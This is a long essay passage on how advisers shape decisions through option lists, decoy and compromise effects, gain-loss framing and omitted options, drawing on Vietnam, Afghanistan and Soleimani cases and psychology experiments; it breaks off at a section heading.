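Gelb and Betts (1979), in *The Irony of Vietnam*, called the device "Option B", whatever letter the middle option had. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013), they say that policy papers offered "two patently unacceptable extremes of humiliating defeat and total war", with Option B between them. They thought it placated both hawks and doves. On that view, the device also gave a divided government a way to agree, and a president might welcome it.

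Papers from late 1964 let us check this description against one decision. On 1 November, Viet Cong guerrillas shelled an American air base at Bien Hoa. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but he set up a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, to draft options. An October paper, described in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, had listed five options, three of which involved negotiation. The group settled on three options and then kept revising them. *Military Pressures Against NVN*, a section of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, traces the changes.

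| Option | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Current operations, plus reprisals for major attacks | The same, plus some low-level pressure on North Vietnam |
| B | Heavy and increasing attacks on the North, leading at some point to talks | Faster, less flexible attacks, with talks in effect dropped |
| C | Milder attacks, meant to bring the North to talks | Stronger attacks and tougher terms, much like the first version of B |

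Option C was the middle option, even though its letter came last. Robert Johnson, an official who commented on the drafts, objected that the stiffer Option C hardly differed from B.

The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* records how President Johnson heard about the options on 19 November. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, described the mildest option as a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable. Johnson asked to hear the three again. This time William Bundy described the mildest option as present policy plus reprisals, and the minutes record no remark on the difference. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, warned that the planners were drifting towards option C. He added that a "devil's advocate" case for negotiation and withdrawal had not advanced. Rusk and William Bundy replied that George Ball, who was writing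 it, had made some progress despite being busy with other assignments.

By the end of the month, all three options included military pressure on North Vietnam, and none offered terms that the North might accept. Gelb and Betts's description therefore fits only in part, because "humiliating defeat" was not one of the three options. The group had dropped withdrawal with almost no discussion. The mildest option left was to continue a policy that everyone agreed was failing.

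The Pentagon Papers suggest that the planners may have sped up B, the harshest option, partly to make it unattractive to "higher authority". Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, seemed puzzled by it. He pointed out that the Chiefs had never explicitly recommended anything so inflexible, and that their own plans allowed the president to suspend the attacks at any time. So B, the option closest to the Chiefs' view, was harsher than what they had proposed. The Pentagon Papers also offer an innocent explanation, that once C had become tougher, the planners may have needed a faster B to keep the two options distinct.

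Johnson's senior advisers eventually combined A with part of C rather than choosing C alone. When they met on 24 November, they generally rejected A because they expected it to lead only to eventual defeat. The Chiefs and the CIA favoured B, while the State Department and the defence secretary's office favoured C. Three days later Maxwell Taylor, by then ambassador in Saigon, proposed an extended version of A followed by the first stages of C, and the advisers adopted it. On 1 December Johnson approved the first phase and agreed to the bombing only in principle.

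The range of the whole list explains more of this than C's position in the middle does. Johnson could choose how much pressure to apply and how soon, but every option led to more pressure. The Pentagon historians concluded that the decision to bomb owed as much to the lack of alternative proposals as to any compelling argument for bombing. They also thought the White House was probably giving the group some guidance. If so, Johnson had helped narrow his own options.

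### Three troop figures for Afghanistan

*Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) reports that during President Barack Obama's review of the war in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2009, the military gave him three options: 20,000 more troops for a mixed approach based on counterterrorism, 40,000 for a counterinsurgency campaign, and 85,000 for a more robust one. The largest figure was politically impossible, and the uniformed military quickly backed 40,000. Obama told the Joint Chiefs, "I have one option that was framed as three options."

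Robert Gates, the defence secretary, worked out a compromise of 30,000 troops, plus 4,500 support troops and a 10% margin. Obama noted that this would probably take the total above 36,000 and complained that the military was "really cooking the thing". He authorised 30,000.

The military's list may have affected the result even though Obama did not choose its middle option. Once 85,000 had dropped out, he was choosing between 20,000 and 40,000 troops, and he settled on 30,000, exactly halfway. The National Interest gives the lowest figure as 10,000 to 11,000, mostly for training Afghan forces. The midpoint between that and 40,000 would have been about 25,000. Nobody knows whether Obama would have chosen fewer troops if the range had started there, but a drafter who expects the decision-maker to pick the midpoint has a reason to care about both ends of the range.

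Obama's advisers had seen the technique earlier that year, when the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel offered them a similar list. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, "Everyone recognized this for the stunt it was." People who recognise the device can allow for it, but those making the requests may then exaggerate to compensate. A former White House official said that when the military expects the White House to halve every request, planners who need 50,000 troops ask for 100,000. A president who accepts that request in full sends twice as many troops as the planners thought necessary, but routinely halving requests means sending too few when a request is honest.

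### When the president picks the extreme

In January 2020 an American airstrike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had put killing him on a list of responses to violence by Iranian-backed groups in Iraq, and that officials did not expect President Donald Trump to choose it. The other options included strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities and militias in Iraq, according to Business Insider. Firstpost, which carried the Times story, adds that since 2001 Pentagon officials have often offered presidents unlikely options to make others look more acceptable.

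On this account the device worked at first. On 28 December Trump rejected killing Soleimani and authorised airstrikes on a militia instead. A few days later, enraged by television reports of an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, he ordered the killing (the New York Times report, as summarised in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Officials Stunned by Trump's Order on Soleimani*). A decision-maker who rejects an option that officials added as a contrast may come back to it in a different mood.

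The officials also seem to have misjudged what this president would refuse. Dawn reports, from the same source, that George W. Bush and Obama had both rejected the option of killing Soleimani because they considered it too provocative. Their refusals may have made the option seem safe to include.

Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020) had all worked on such decisions in government. In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, they say that staff give throwaway options much less attention and planning than the preferred one, so a decision-maker who picks a throwaway gets the course his government has thought about least. They add that this style of memo assumes the decision-maker knows which options are throwaways, which isn't always true.

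The Soleimani option may not have been a throwaway. MSNBC reported a rival account, also from officials, in which the defence secretary, Mark Esper, set out the arguments on both sides and made clear that he favoured the killing. Military leaders later told Trump that striking Soleimani at the airport late at night would probably cause fewer casualties than the other options. If this account is right, the Pentagon recommended the strike and Trump took its advice. Neither account is conclusive, because the officials who spoke to reporters may have wanted to distance themselves from the decision or share the credit for it.

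If the New York Times was right, the case shows the main weakness of this device compared with leaving options out, which is that the decision-maker can choose the extreme option. If the transport minister has favoured the roundabout all along, she will choose it when the official includes it as the expensive extreme to make the traffic lights look reasonable. He could have prevented this by leaving the roundabout out of her memo.

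### What an extra option does to a choice

None of these cases shows what the same president would have done with a different list, so the best evidence on the effect of position comes from experiments.

Suppose the minister is choosing between a lower speed limit and traffic lights, and her official wants the lights. He can add one of two other options.

| Option | Cost | Crashes prevented each year |
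|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | £50,000 | 2 |
| Lights | £300,000 | 5 |
| Underpass (added as an extreme) | £2 million | 8 |
| Older type of lights (added as a decoy) | £400,000 | 4 |

The underpass makes the lights the middle option on both cost and safety. If more people choose the lights as a result, psychologists call it a compromise effect. The older lights cost more than the new ones and prevent fewer crashes, so nobody has a reason to choose them. But they prevent more crashes than the speed limit does, so they make only the new lights look good by comparison. If more people then choose the new lights, that is a decoy effect.

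Neither addition should make someone with a settled ranking of the options switch from the speed limit to the lights. She might switch to the underpass if she liked it best, but seeing it on the list gives her no information about whether the lights are worth an extra £250,000.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding a decoy, an option worse than another in every respect, tended to increase support for the better one. They tested this on students choosing among products such as beers, cars and restaurants. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that products also tended to gain support when they became the compromise between two others. He argued that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can most easily justify. Both effects tended to be stronger when people expected to defend their choice to others. Ministers constantly have to do this, and a middle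 option gives them an answer to critics on both sides.

In a later experiment by Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992), people choosing between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. When other people could also choose a $470 camera, 57% took the $240 one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera's share rose by seven percentage points, although a third option should, if anything, have reduced it.

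For an official, though, the 21% who chose the expensive camera may matter more than the seven points the middle one gained. If he wanted the middle option and thought the expensive one would be a disaster, adding the expensive one would slightly raise his chance of getting what he wanted but create a one-in-five chance of disaster. The same trade-off applies when a minister is choosing, although the camera buyers' percentages don't carry over to her. It explains why a careful drafter would choose an extreme that nobody could accept, even though an extreme with some appeal might make the middle look like a more natural compromise.

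Mark Kelman, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended this work to law in 1996. In one of their hypothetical cases, people had to decide which offence a killer had committed. They were more willing to convict him of a given offence when the list also included a more serious one, which made the given offence the middle option. The researchers also found that an option gained support when they added a similar but clearly inferior one. Choosing a verdict is closer to a government decision than choosing a beer is, because the choice affects somebody else and has to rest on reasons. But the participants read only short summaries, without the evidence, argument and deliberation of a trial.

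### Decoys outside the laboratory

Decoy effects have proved fragile. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect appeared when they described options with numbers, but mostly vanished when people could see pictures of the options or try them. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn described 91 attempts to produce it, many using pictures or verbal descriptions. Only 11 succeeded reliably. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is inferior and do not already have a firm preference.

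A minister who has thought about road safety for years may well have a firm preference, and may not notice a decoy buried in four pages of prose. But many option memos end with a table that scores each option on cost, speed and risk, which is very close to the format in which decoys work best. These failures also concern decoys rather than compromises, so they are not direct evidence against the middle option's advantage.

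Tests on people who make such choices for a living are less common. Janet Schwartz and Gretchen Chapman (1999) found a decoy effect among hospital doctors who chose between drugs on paper, which suggests that expertise does not remove it. There is much less evidence about ministers and military officers. A general's memo differs from a list of cameras because the president knows who wrote it, can guess what the general wants and can ask questions. The claim that position alone influences presidents therefore rests mostly on an analogy with shoppers, mock jurors and doctors.

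The historical cases can be explained without a preference for the middle option. If a president will accept neither defeat nor a wider war, he will choose the only other course on the list wherever the drafter puts it. Kissinger's "absurd alternatives" work this way. They reduce a three-option memo to a single offer, much like the budgets Oregon's superintendents put to voters, except that the president may feel he has made a choice. Position can matter only when he would accept at least two of the options.

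One way to separate the two explanations is to offer the Afghan figures to similar officials in different lists. The military's choice, 40,000, is the middle option in a list of 20,000, 40,000 and 85,000, but the highest in a list of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. If officials with the same information about each figure chose 40,000 less often from the second list, the range of options would partly explain the choice. If they chose it equally often, the case for 40,000 would be enough to explain the result.

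### Why an honest memo may look the same

Middle options are often better. The first £300,000 spent on a junction may prevent more crashes than the next £300,000, and a drafter who has found a sensible level of spending can help the minister by showing what she would get for less money and for more. The preferred option is then in the middle because the drafter started from it.

Military planners can produce such a list without meaning to manipulate anyone. Davidson and colleagues explain that American doctrine expects commanders to develop several courses of action, but time often allows thorough work on only one. Planners add less detailed "high" and "low" versions. Obama would have been right to say that he had one option framed as three, even if nobody had meant to limit his choice.

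The minister can also learn from the range of options. If she has no idea what a safe junction costs and trusts her official to have listed the reasonable possibilities, it makes sense for her to avoid the extremes, but an official who rigs the memo exploits that trust.

The middle option is sometimes the worst. Half a bridge, for example, costs a great deal and carries no traffic. In 1964 Johnson's advisers saw gradual pressure on North Vietnam as a moderate step that would keep his later choices open. The intelligence members of the working group thought bombing was very unlikely to break the North's will, while the Joint Chiefs thought the United States would have to hit the North's capabilities hard to have any effect. These views conflicted, but both were reasons to doubt the middle option.

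Officers, for their part, complain that civilians want to see options before they decide on an aim, whereas planners need an aim before they can work out the ships, troops and supplies. Civilians may also ask for something that nobody can deliver, and it is part of an officer's job to leave such an option off the list. In early 2018 White House officials reportedly wanted a limited "bloody nose" strike on North Korea and thought the Pentagon was stalling. *Frustrations at the White House and the Pentagon* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the White House had probably asked for a strike that would do great damage at little risk of retaliation, and that no such strike existed.

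Advisors can prepare several real options if they have time. In 2013 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent the Senate a short public letter with five military options for Syria, each with its own aim, costs and risks. His staff had been planning for about two years by then.

### Evidence of a rigged memo

Thin planning for the outer options is weak evidence that advisors didn't want them chosen, because a shortage of time also leads to thin planning. An option's feasibility is also weak evidence that advisors wanted it chosen. American forces were able to kill Soleimani whether or not anyone at the Pentagon wanted the president to choose that option.

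A more revealing test is to ask the people who favour an outer option whether it matches what they proposed. If the Joint Chiefs say that Option B is harsher than anything they proposed, somebody has either misunderstood them or made their case look worse than it is. Drafts can help show which happened. A note that an option "needs to look less attractive" would be strong evidence of rigging, while a note that two options had become too similar would support the innocent explanation for B.

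Another check is to add missing options to the list. Pillar points out that a fuller set of options may fall mostly on one side of the supposed middle. In 1964 an outsider could have added withdrawal, a neutral South Vietnam and a negotiated settlement, all milder than A. Option C would then have been near the aggressive end of the list. An honest drafter may also have left such options out, but he should be able to give a reason that does not depend on where he wanted the middle to fall.

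It is suspicious if a department's past memos always list its favourite second, but a habit of planning one option and adding variants would produce the same pattern. The decision-maker should be able to tell the difference by ruling out the favourite and asking for the next best course. A department that took its other options seriously can say which one it would now recommend and begin work on it. If it returns with a slightly altered favourite between two new extremes, she has good reason to think that the first list was rigged as well.

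## Do experienced politicians, officials and experts fall for framing?

At least in surveys, many legislators, aid officials and doctors choose differently when researchers describe the same outcomes in different words. In the best comparison, legislators were no more resistant than ordinary citizens. An official may therefore be able to influence a choice by changing only how the options are worded.

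The standard test is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Unless the government acts, a disease will probably kill 600 people. Some participants choose between these two programmes:

- A saves 200 people.
- B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

The others see the same programmes described by deaths:

- C leads to 400 deaths.
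- D has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. In the original study, 72% of participants chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, but only 22% did when they read about deaths. People may reasonably like or dislike gambling with lives, but it is puzzling that their preference depends on the wording.

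### Gains, losses and the starting point

Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and the wording can set that point. Someone who reads "200 saved" may start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while someone who reads "400 die" may start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

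People also respond less to each additional life than to the one before. Suppose the value of saving x lives is √x. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so people would choose the certain programme. Now suppose the badness of x deaths is 2√x. Then 400 certain deaths score 40, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths scores 32.7, so they would choose the gamble.

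The 2 in the second formula stands for loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. It makes no difference in the disease problem because it doubles both scores, but it matters when one option contains both gains and losses. If a plan creates 100 jobs in one town and destroys 80 in another, a minister who counts losses double may feel that it leaves the country 60 jobs worse off. Her official can avoid this by reporting only the net gain of 20 jobs, though she may want to know that one town would lose 80.

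A goal can also serve as a reference point. *Choice in politics* (Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken, 2015) gives the example of a politician who campaigns on cutting unemployment from 10% to 8%. Once he thinks of 8% as normal, staying at 10% feels like a loss, and he may take bigger risks to avoid it. An official who writes the target into the first line of a memo could have the same effect on a minister.

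### The same facts or different reasons

The two versions of the disease problem differ only in wording, and anyone can get from one to the other by subtracting from 600. Political scientists also use "framing" more loosely, to mean stressing some considerations and not others. Druckman and Nelson, in *Framing and Deliberation*, give the example of a rally by a hate group. If a speaker describes the rally as a matter of free speech, the audience will base its opinion on free speech.

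Emphasis of this kind is close to Riker's manipulation of dimensions. A minister who turns against the roundabout because of the allotments has a new reason to oppose it. But if she would approve the traffic lights when told that "nine crashes in ten injure nobody" and refuse them when told that "one crash in ten injures someone", she has no such reason, because both statements report the same fact. Evidence that emphasis sways people therefore doesn't show that equivalent wording does, and most of the experiments on elites test equivalent wording.

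### Politicians, aid officials and doctors

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified disease problem to 440 serving local politicians in the United States. The wording changed their stated willingness to take risks. A prompt about democratic accountability increased that willingness, but only among politicians interested in seeking re-election.

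Sheffer and other colleagues had also put the problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. According to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, the wording shifted the legislators' choices by 39 percentage points and the citizens' by 35. The effect was large in Belgium and Canada. In Israel it was smaller and not statistically significant, but only 29 Israeli legislators took part. Stressing accountability had no clear effect in this study, as it led Belgian legislators to gamble less and Canadian legislators to gamble more.

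In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas and colleagues gave politicians political choices with uncertain results. The politicians' answers violated expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. But the politicians were less cautious about gains than students were, and less inclined to gamble over losses, which suggests that experience may help a little.

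Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals*, studied staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development who prepare policy for others to approve. These officials were also swayed by whether the researchers described outcomes as gains or losses. An advisor who slants a memo may already have been influenced by someone else's wording.

In the best-known medical study, published in 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, along with patients and graduate students, to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but about 10% of patients died during or soon after the operation. 84% of the physicians chose surgery when the figures gave the chance of living, but only 50% did when the figures gave the chance of dying. Both treatments were risky, unlike in the disease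 problem, where one option is certain, so "10% die" may simply have sounded more alarming than "90% live".

Kuehnhanss and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to economic policy. They gave 127 students and professionals the disease problem and three invented European decisions: how to structure a bailout, which trade agreement to sign for industrial materials, and how to liberalise an industry at the risk of job losses.

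| Study | Participants | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffer and Loewen | 440 US local politicians | Modified disease problem | Wording changed willingness to take risks |
| Sheffer and others | 154 legislators in three countries | Disease problem | 41% gambled over gains, 80% over losses |
| The same | 1,557 citizens | Disease problem | 36% and 71% |
| Fatas and others | Politicians, compared with students | Political choices under risk | Less cautious over gains and less risk-seeking over losses than students |
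| Banuri and colleagues | World Bank and UK aid staff | Development problems | Gain and loss wording changed choices |
| McNeil and colleagues | Physicians | Surgery or radiation | 84% chose surgery when told the chance of living, 50% when told the chance of dying |
| Kuehnhanss and colleagues | 127 students and professionals | Disease problem | 38% gambled over gains, 70% over losses |
| The same | The same | Bailout | 25% and 65% |
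| The same | The same | Trade agreement | 30% and 49% |
| The same | The same | Jobs | 22% and 48% |

Only about 6% of the participants in the economic study were public officials, so Kuehnhanss and colleagues used education and work experience to measure expertise. Expertise made no consistent difference to the effect of framing. Among the 59 people with at least five years of university study and some work experience, the wording shifted choices by 52 percentage points on the bailout, 36 on trade and 11 on jobs. Among the other 68, the shifts were 28, 4 and 39. Each percentage is based on a few dozen answers at most, so the differences between topics may be noise. But the figures give no evidence that education and work experience protect people from framing.

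The same participants were not clearly swayed by the framing of another well-known problem. In 1988 George Quattrone and Tversky asked people to trade inflation against jobs. When the options gave unemployment as 5% or 10%, 64% accepted higher inflation in return for more jobs. When the options gave employment as 95% or 90%, 46% did. Doubling unemployment sounds much worse than losing five points of employment, although they are the same change. In the later study the figures were 53% and 44%. With 127 people, that gap is too small to establish an effect and too imprecise to rule out one as large as the original.

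### A taste for risk is different from a weakness for wording

Averaged over both wordings, 63% of the legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel chose the gamble, against 54% of the citizens. The legislators were therefore more willing to accept risk, but these averages don't measure how easily the wording swayed either group.

Suppose 80% of one cabinet would choose a gamble whether its outcomes were described as gains or losses, while 30% of another would choose it when they were described as gains and 70% when they were described as losses. The first cabinet takes far more risks. An official needs to know its taste for risk to predict its decision, but he can't change that decision by rewording the options. The second cabinet is moderate on average, but he can turn a minority for the gamble into a majority by describing the outcomes as losses.

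The legislators may have been more willing to take risks than citizens, although the margin of error for their 63% runs from 53% to 71%. Their 39-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from the citizens' 35-point shift. By contrast, *The Biases of Policymakers*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, found that World Bank and British officials were more cautious when making policy decisions. A job may well change how much risk people accept without making them less sensitive to wording.

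### Are elites different from everyone else?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After he corrected for the large number of tests, the effects differed significantly in only 19 comparisons, or 12%. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he also argues that many gaps in political attitudes between elites and the public come from "basic compositional differences", such as age and education, rather than expertise.

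Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's main result but found a weakness in it. When they dropped placebo and non-political treatments and merged similar ones, the share of significant differences between elites and the public rose to 23%. More seriously, only 28 treatments clearly changed the public's answers, and only 30 the elites'. An experiment that moves neither group provides little evidence about whether they respond alike.

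This objection is weaker for the disease problem, because the wording had a large effect on both legislators and citizens. The figures from Guntermann and Lenz also suggest that elites and the public are most alike where psychologists had already established a bias. Before the correction for multiple tests, elites and the public differed significantly in 5 of the 24 merged comparisons about such biases, against 27 of the remaining 66. Elites may differ from the public more in their views on trade or war than in how they respond to "200 saved" and "400 die".

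Kahneman reported in 2011 that Tversky had tried the problem on public-health officials, including people who made decisions about vaccines, and that the framing swayed them too. When he showed them that their answers conflicted, they responded with "embarrassed silence". The anecdote is weak evidence because it comes without numbers.

### A pandemic as a test

In 2014, 36 research teams repeated the disease problem in a joint project and found the effect again, but at only 53% to 67% of its original size. Their participants were deciding about an imaginary disease. In the autumn of 2020, when the coronavirus was killing thousands of people a week, Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans how their state should relax its coronavirus restrictions. The numbers were the same as in the original problem, except that the 600 deaths were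 weekly.

The certain option was only about 5 points more popular when people read about lives saved, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gaines had expected people to think harder about a familiar and serious choice, which would explain the result. But the gap was about 20 points among the 134 people who said a friend, relative or colleague had died of the disease, compared with 6 points among those who said they knew nobody who had died. The larger gap could be chance in such a small group, but it doesn't fit the idea that framing affects people less when the choice is serious.

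Other researchers ran similar tests in 2020. Gaines compared his result with 11 estimates from six other articles, and most were at least as large as the 2014 estimate, though none matched the original. Naming the coronavirus instead of a generic disease made little visible difference. His wording may have mattered, because in the version about lives saved he wrote "200 of those 600 people", which makes the arithmetic easier. But his results differed most from the original in the version about deaths, which did not have that phrase. Overall, the evidence favours a real effect that is smaller than the original and sometimes fails to appear, for reasons nobody has established.

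### What does "200 saved" mean?

"I have two children" normally means exactly two, but "the lifeboat saved 200 people" leaves open that others got out another way. If readers take "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", programme A is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If they take "400 people will die" as "at least 400", programme C is worse than the gamble. Someone who reads the sentences this way should choose A in one version and D in the other, and this would be consistent because the two versions would describe different outcomes to her.

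In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel tested whether framing effects arise because people read the numbers as minimums. The effect vanished when he stated that the numbers were exact and returned when he wrote "at least". Most people said they had read the standard version as "at least". But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect survived when they removed the ambiguity, so this explanation is disputed.

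Kuehnhanss and colleagues discuss a related idea from Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner, who point out that the description of each certain option is incomplete. "400 will die" leaves out the other 200, and readers may take it as a rough estimate, while the gamble's description covers every possibility. But Peter Bohm and Hans Lind described the outcomes in full to Swedish students and still found framing effects. Deborah Frisch found them even among people who agreed, on reflection, that they should treat the two versions alike. So a difference in meaning probably explains only part of the effect.

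Wording can also be a clue to what the writer thinks. The psychologist Craig McKenzie argues that speakers "leak" information through their choice of frame. An official who writes "this plan saves 200 people" probably regards that as an achievement, and one who writes "400 people will die under this plan" probably doesn't. A minister who trusts her official has good reason to take the hint, but she can still be manipulated, because an official who knows how she reads his memos can choose wording that gives her the impression he wants.

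### Opposing words and other people

In most of these experiments, people see one wording and answer alone. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman gave some participants both wordings and had others discuss the problem in groups whose members had read different versions. Both changes greatly reduced the framing effect and often removed it. Discussion reduced it less when everyone had read the same version.

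Druckman and Nelson found a similar result for emphasis framing. Conversations about campaign finance reform cancelled the influence of a slanted article when participants had conflicting perspectives, but not when they all shared the same one. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri had policy professionals discuss a problem and concluded that discussion may reduce some of the professionals' biases.

Discussion alone seems to do much less. Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, recruited 34 groups of three from student clubs, offices and laboratories, so the members already knew one another. The problem concerned an outbreak of West Nile virus at their university, and everyone in a group read the same version. Among people who answered alone first, 50% chose the gamble when the options were framed as gains and 80% when they were framed as losses,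 compared with 56% and 82% of groups. The difference between the two frames was not statistically significant for groups, but with only 34 groups that is weak evidence that discussion helped, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between groups and individuals.

The content of the groups' discussions mattered more than discussion itself. Of the 18 groups that read about gains, ten gave no reason that mentioned certainty, and eight of those ten gambled. The other eight did mention certainty, and six of them took the certain option. The groups wrote their reasons after deciding, so some may have been justifications, but the wording seems to work by making people think of particular arguments.

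Earlier studies had disagreed about whether groups are less susceptible to framing than individuals. Margaret Neale and colleagues found in 1986 that they were. Paul Paese and colleagues found in 1993 that it depended on which wording members had read alone beforehand. Groups were more susceptible when members had already read the same wording, at least for the gain wording, and less susceptible when they had read the opposite wording.

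Cabinets can resemble either kind of group. If each minister arrives with a brief from her own department, one may have read about the jobs a plan saves and another about the jobs it destroys, and they will probably correct each other. If they have all read the same paper from one central office, they may only reinforce its framing.

### From a survey question to a memo

Wording is unusually likely to affect the choice in the disease problem, because both programmes save 200 people on average and differ only in risk. Options in a real memo are rarely so evenly matched. If the gamble had a one-third chance of saving 900 people, some who preferred the certain 200 would switch to the gamble whatever the wording. A 39-point shift among legislators therefore doesn't mean that an official can reverse 39% of a minister's decisions. The official has most influence when the minister is already close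 to indifferent, which is also when the compromise effect should help him most.

Hearing a plan described in different ways also helps protect a minister from framing. Her opponents will describe it in the worst terms they can find, and a careful adviser will warn her about those terms in advance. Gaines notes that during the pandemic people defended and attacked policies in terms of both lives saved and lives lost, more or less haphazardly, so a decision-maker would have heard both versions many times before choosing.

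On the other hand, a minister may have forty problems to deal with, while a survey participant has only one. Kuehnhanss and colleagues suggest that people think less about routine problems than about a crisis and rely more on instinct, especially once they are experienced. Real forecasts are also vaguer than "200 people", which leaves readers more room to infer what the writer means. Outside surveys, Monika Bütler and Michel Maréchal found framing effects in a Swiss referendum whose result was binding on those voting, though they studied voters rather than ministers.

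These experiments are good evidence that seniority doesn't make decision-makers immune to framing, but poor evidence of how often wording changes what a government does, because nobody has randomly varied the wording of real submissions to ministers and counted how many they signed. A minister who reads a memo that says "saves 200 of 600 lives" can write "400 die" in the margin, because the memo gives her both numbers. She can't use subtraction to recover an option that nobody mentioned, such as a roundabout.

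## Do decision-makers notice which options are missing?

Decision-makers often don't notice missing options, and even when warned that a list is incomplete, they underestimate how much it leaves out. This failure to allow for options or facts that are not shown is called omission neglect. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on whether people notice missing causes of a breakdown, missing facts about products, or missing goals of their own. Fewer experiments test missing options directly.

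### The car that would not start

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort possible problems into branches, to work out how a complex system could fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when some branches are missing. Their tree sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

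*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper by the same psychologists, gives the details. One group of 93 people saw the full tree, and two groups of 29 and 26 students saw trees with three branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

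People who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8 to "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 under "other", but they put only 14. If they had ignored the missing causes altogether and scaled up their estimates for the rest to total 100, they would have put 12.8 under "other", very close to their actual figure.

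| Group | Branches removed | "Other" if they ignored the missing causes | "Other" in fact | "Other" if they allowed for them fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

This comparison works even though nobody knows the true causes of starting failures, because it tests only whether the groups' answers fit together.

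The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because although the mechanics put less than half of what they should have under "other", they came much closer than students who saw the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, 16 of them with the shortened tree, so the difference could be chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.

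In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. An official who lists three risks of a project instead of six may therefore draw attention away from the other three and also make the whole project look safer.

### Forgetting, sorting and trusting

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people put too little under "other". The first is availability, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who reads about batteries and fuel thinks of flat batteries and empty tanks, and may not think of spark plugs.

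The second explanation is that the categories are ambiguous. If the ignition branch is missing, someone who thinks of a faulty spark plug may count it under "other engine problems", where the researchers didn't expect it. The third is that people find the tree credible. They assume that whoever drew it included the main causes, so they expect "other" to account for few cases.

To separate the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible a cover story was and had people generate causes of the fault separately. The original results are some evidence that trust isn't the whole explanation, because the instructions said the tree was probably incomplete. But readers could have taken that to mean that only rare causes were missing.

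A minister's best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If she trusts her official too much, learning that he has a favourite option may be enough to make her suspicious of his memo. But if the missing option, such as a roundabout, doesn't come to mind, suspicion alone won't help her think of it.

Leaving a cause out of a report can hide an option from decision-makers. If a report on crashes at a junction lists speeding, drink-driving and poor lighting as causes but omits the road layout, its readers have no reason to consider a roundabout. This can happen even if every cause listed is real.

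### How many options people think of

A minister who can't rely on the memo might try to list the options herself. Psychologists call this act generation. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* describes earlier research in which college students working on realistic problems rarely thought of all the actions worth considering. Several studies repeated the result. In one, Pliske, Gettys and colleagues offered substantial sums of money for better performance, but the students didn't produce more options or better ones.

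Laziness is probably not the main cause, because students who were holding back ideas to save effort should have listed at least a few more for the money. They also may not have known their lists were short. In the fault-tree study, removing large parts of the diagram had little effect on how complete people thought it was.

### Objectives people forget

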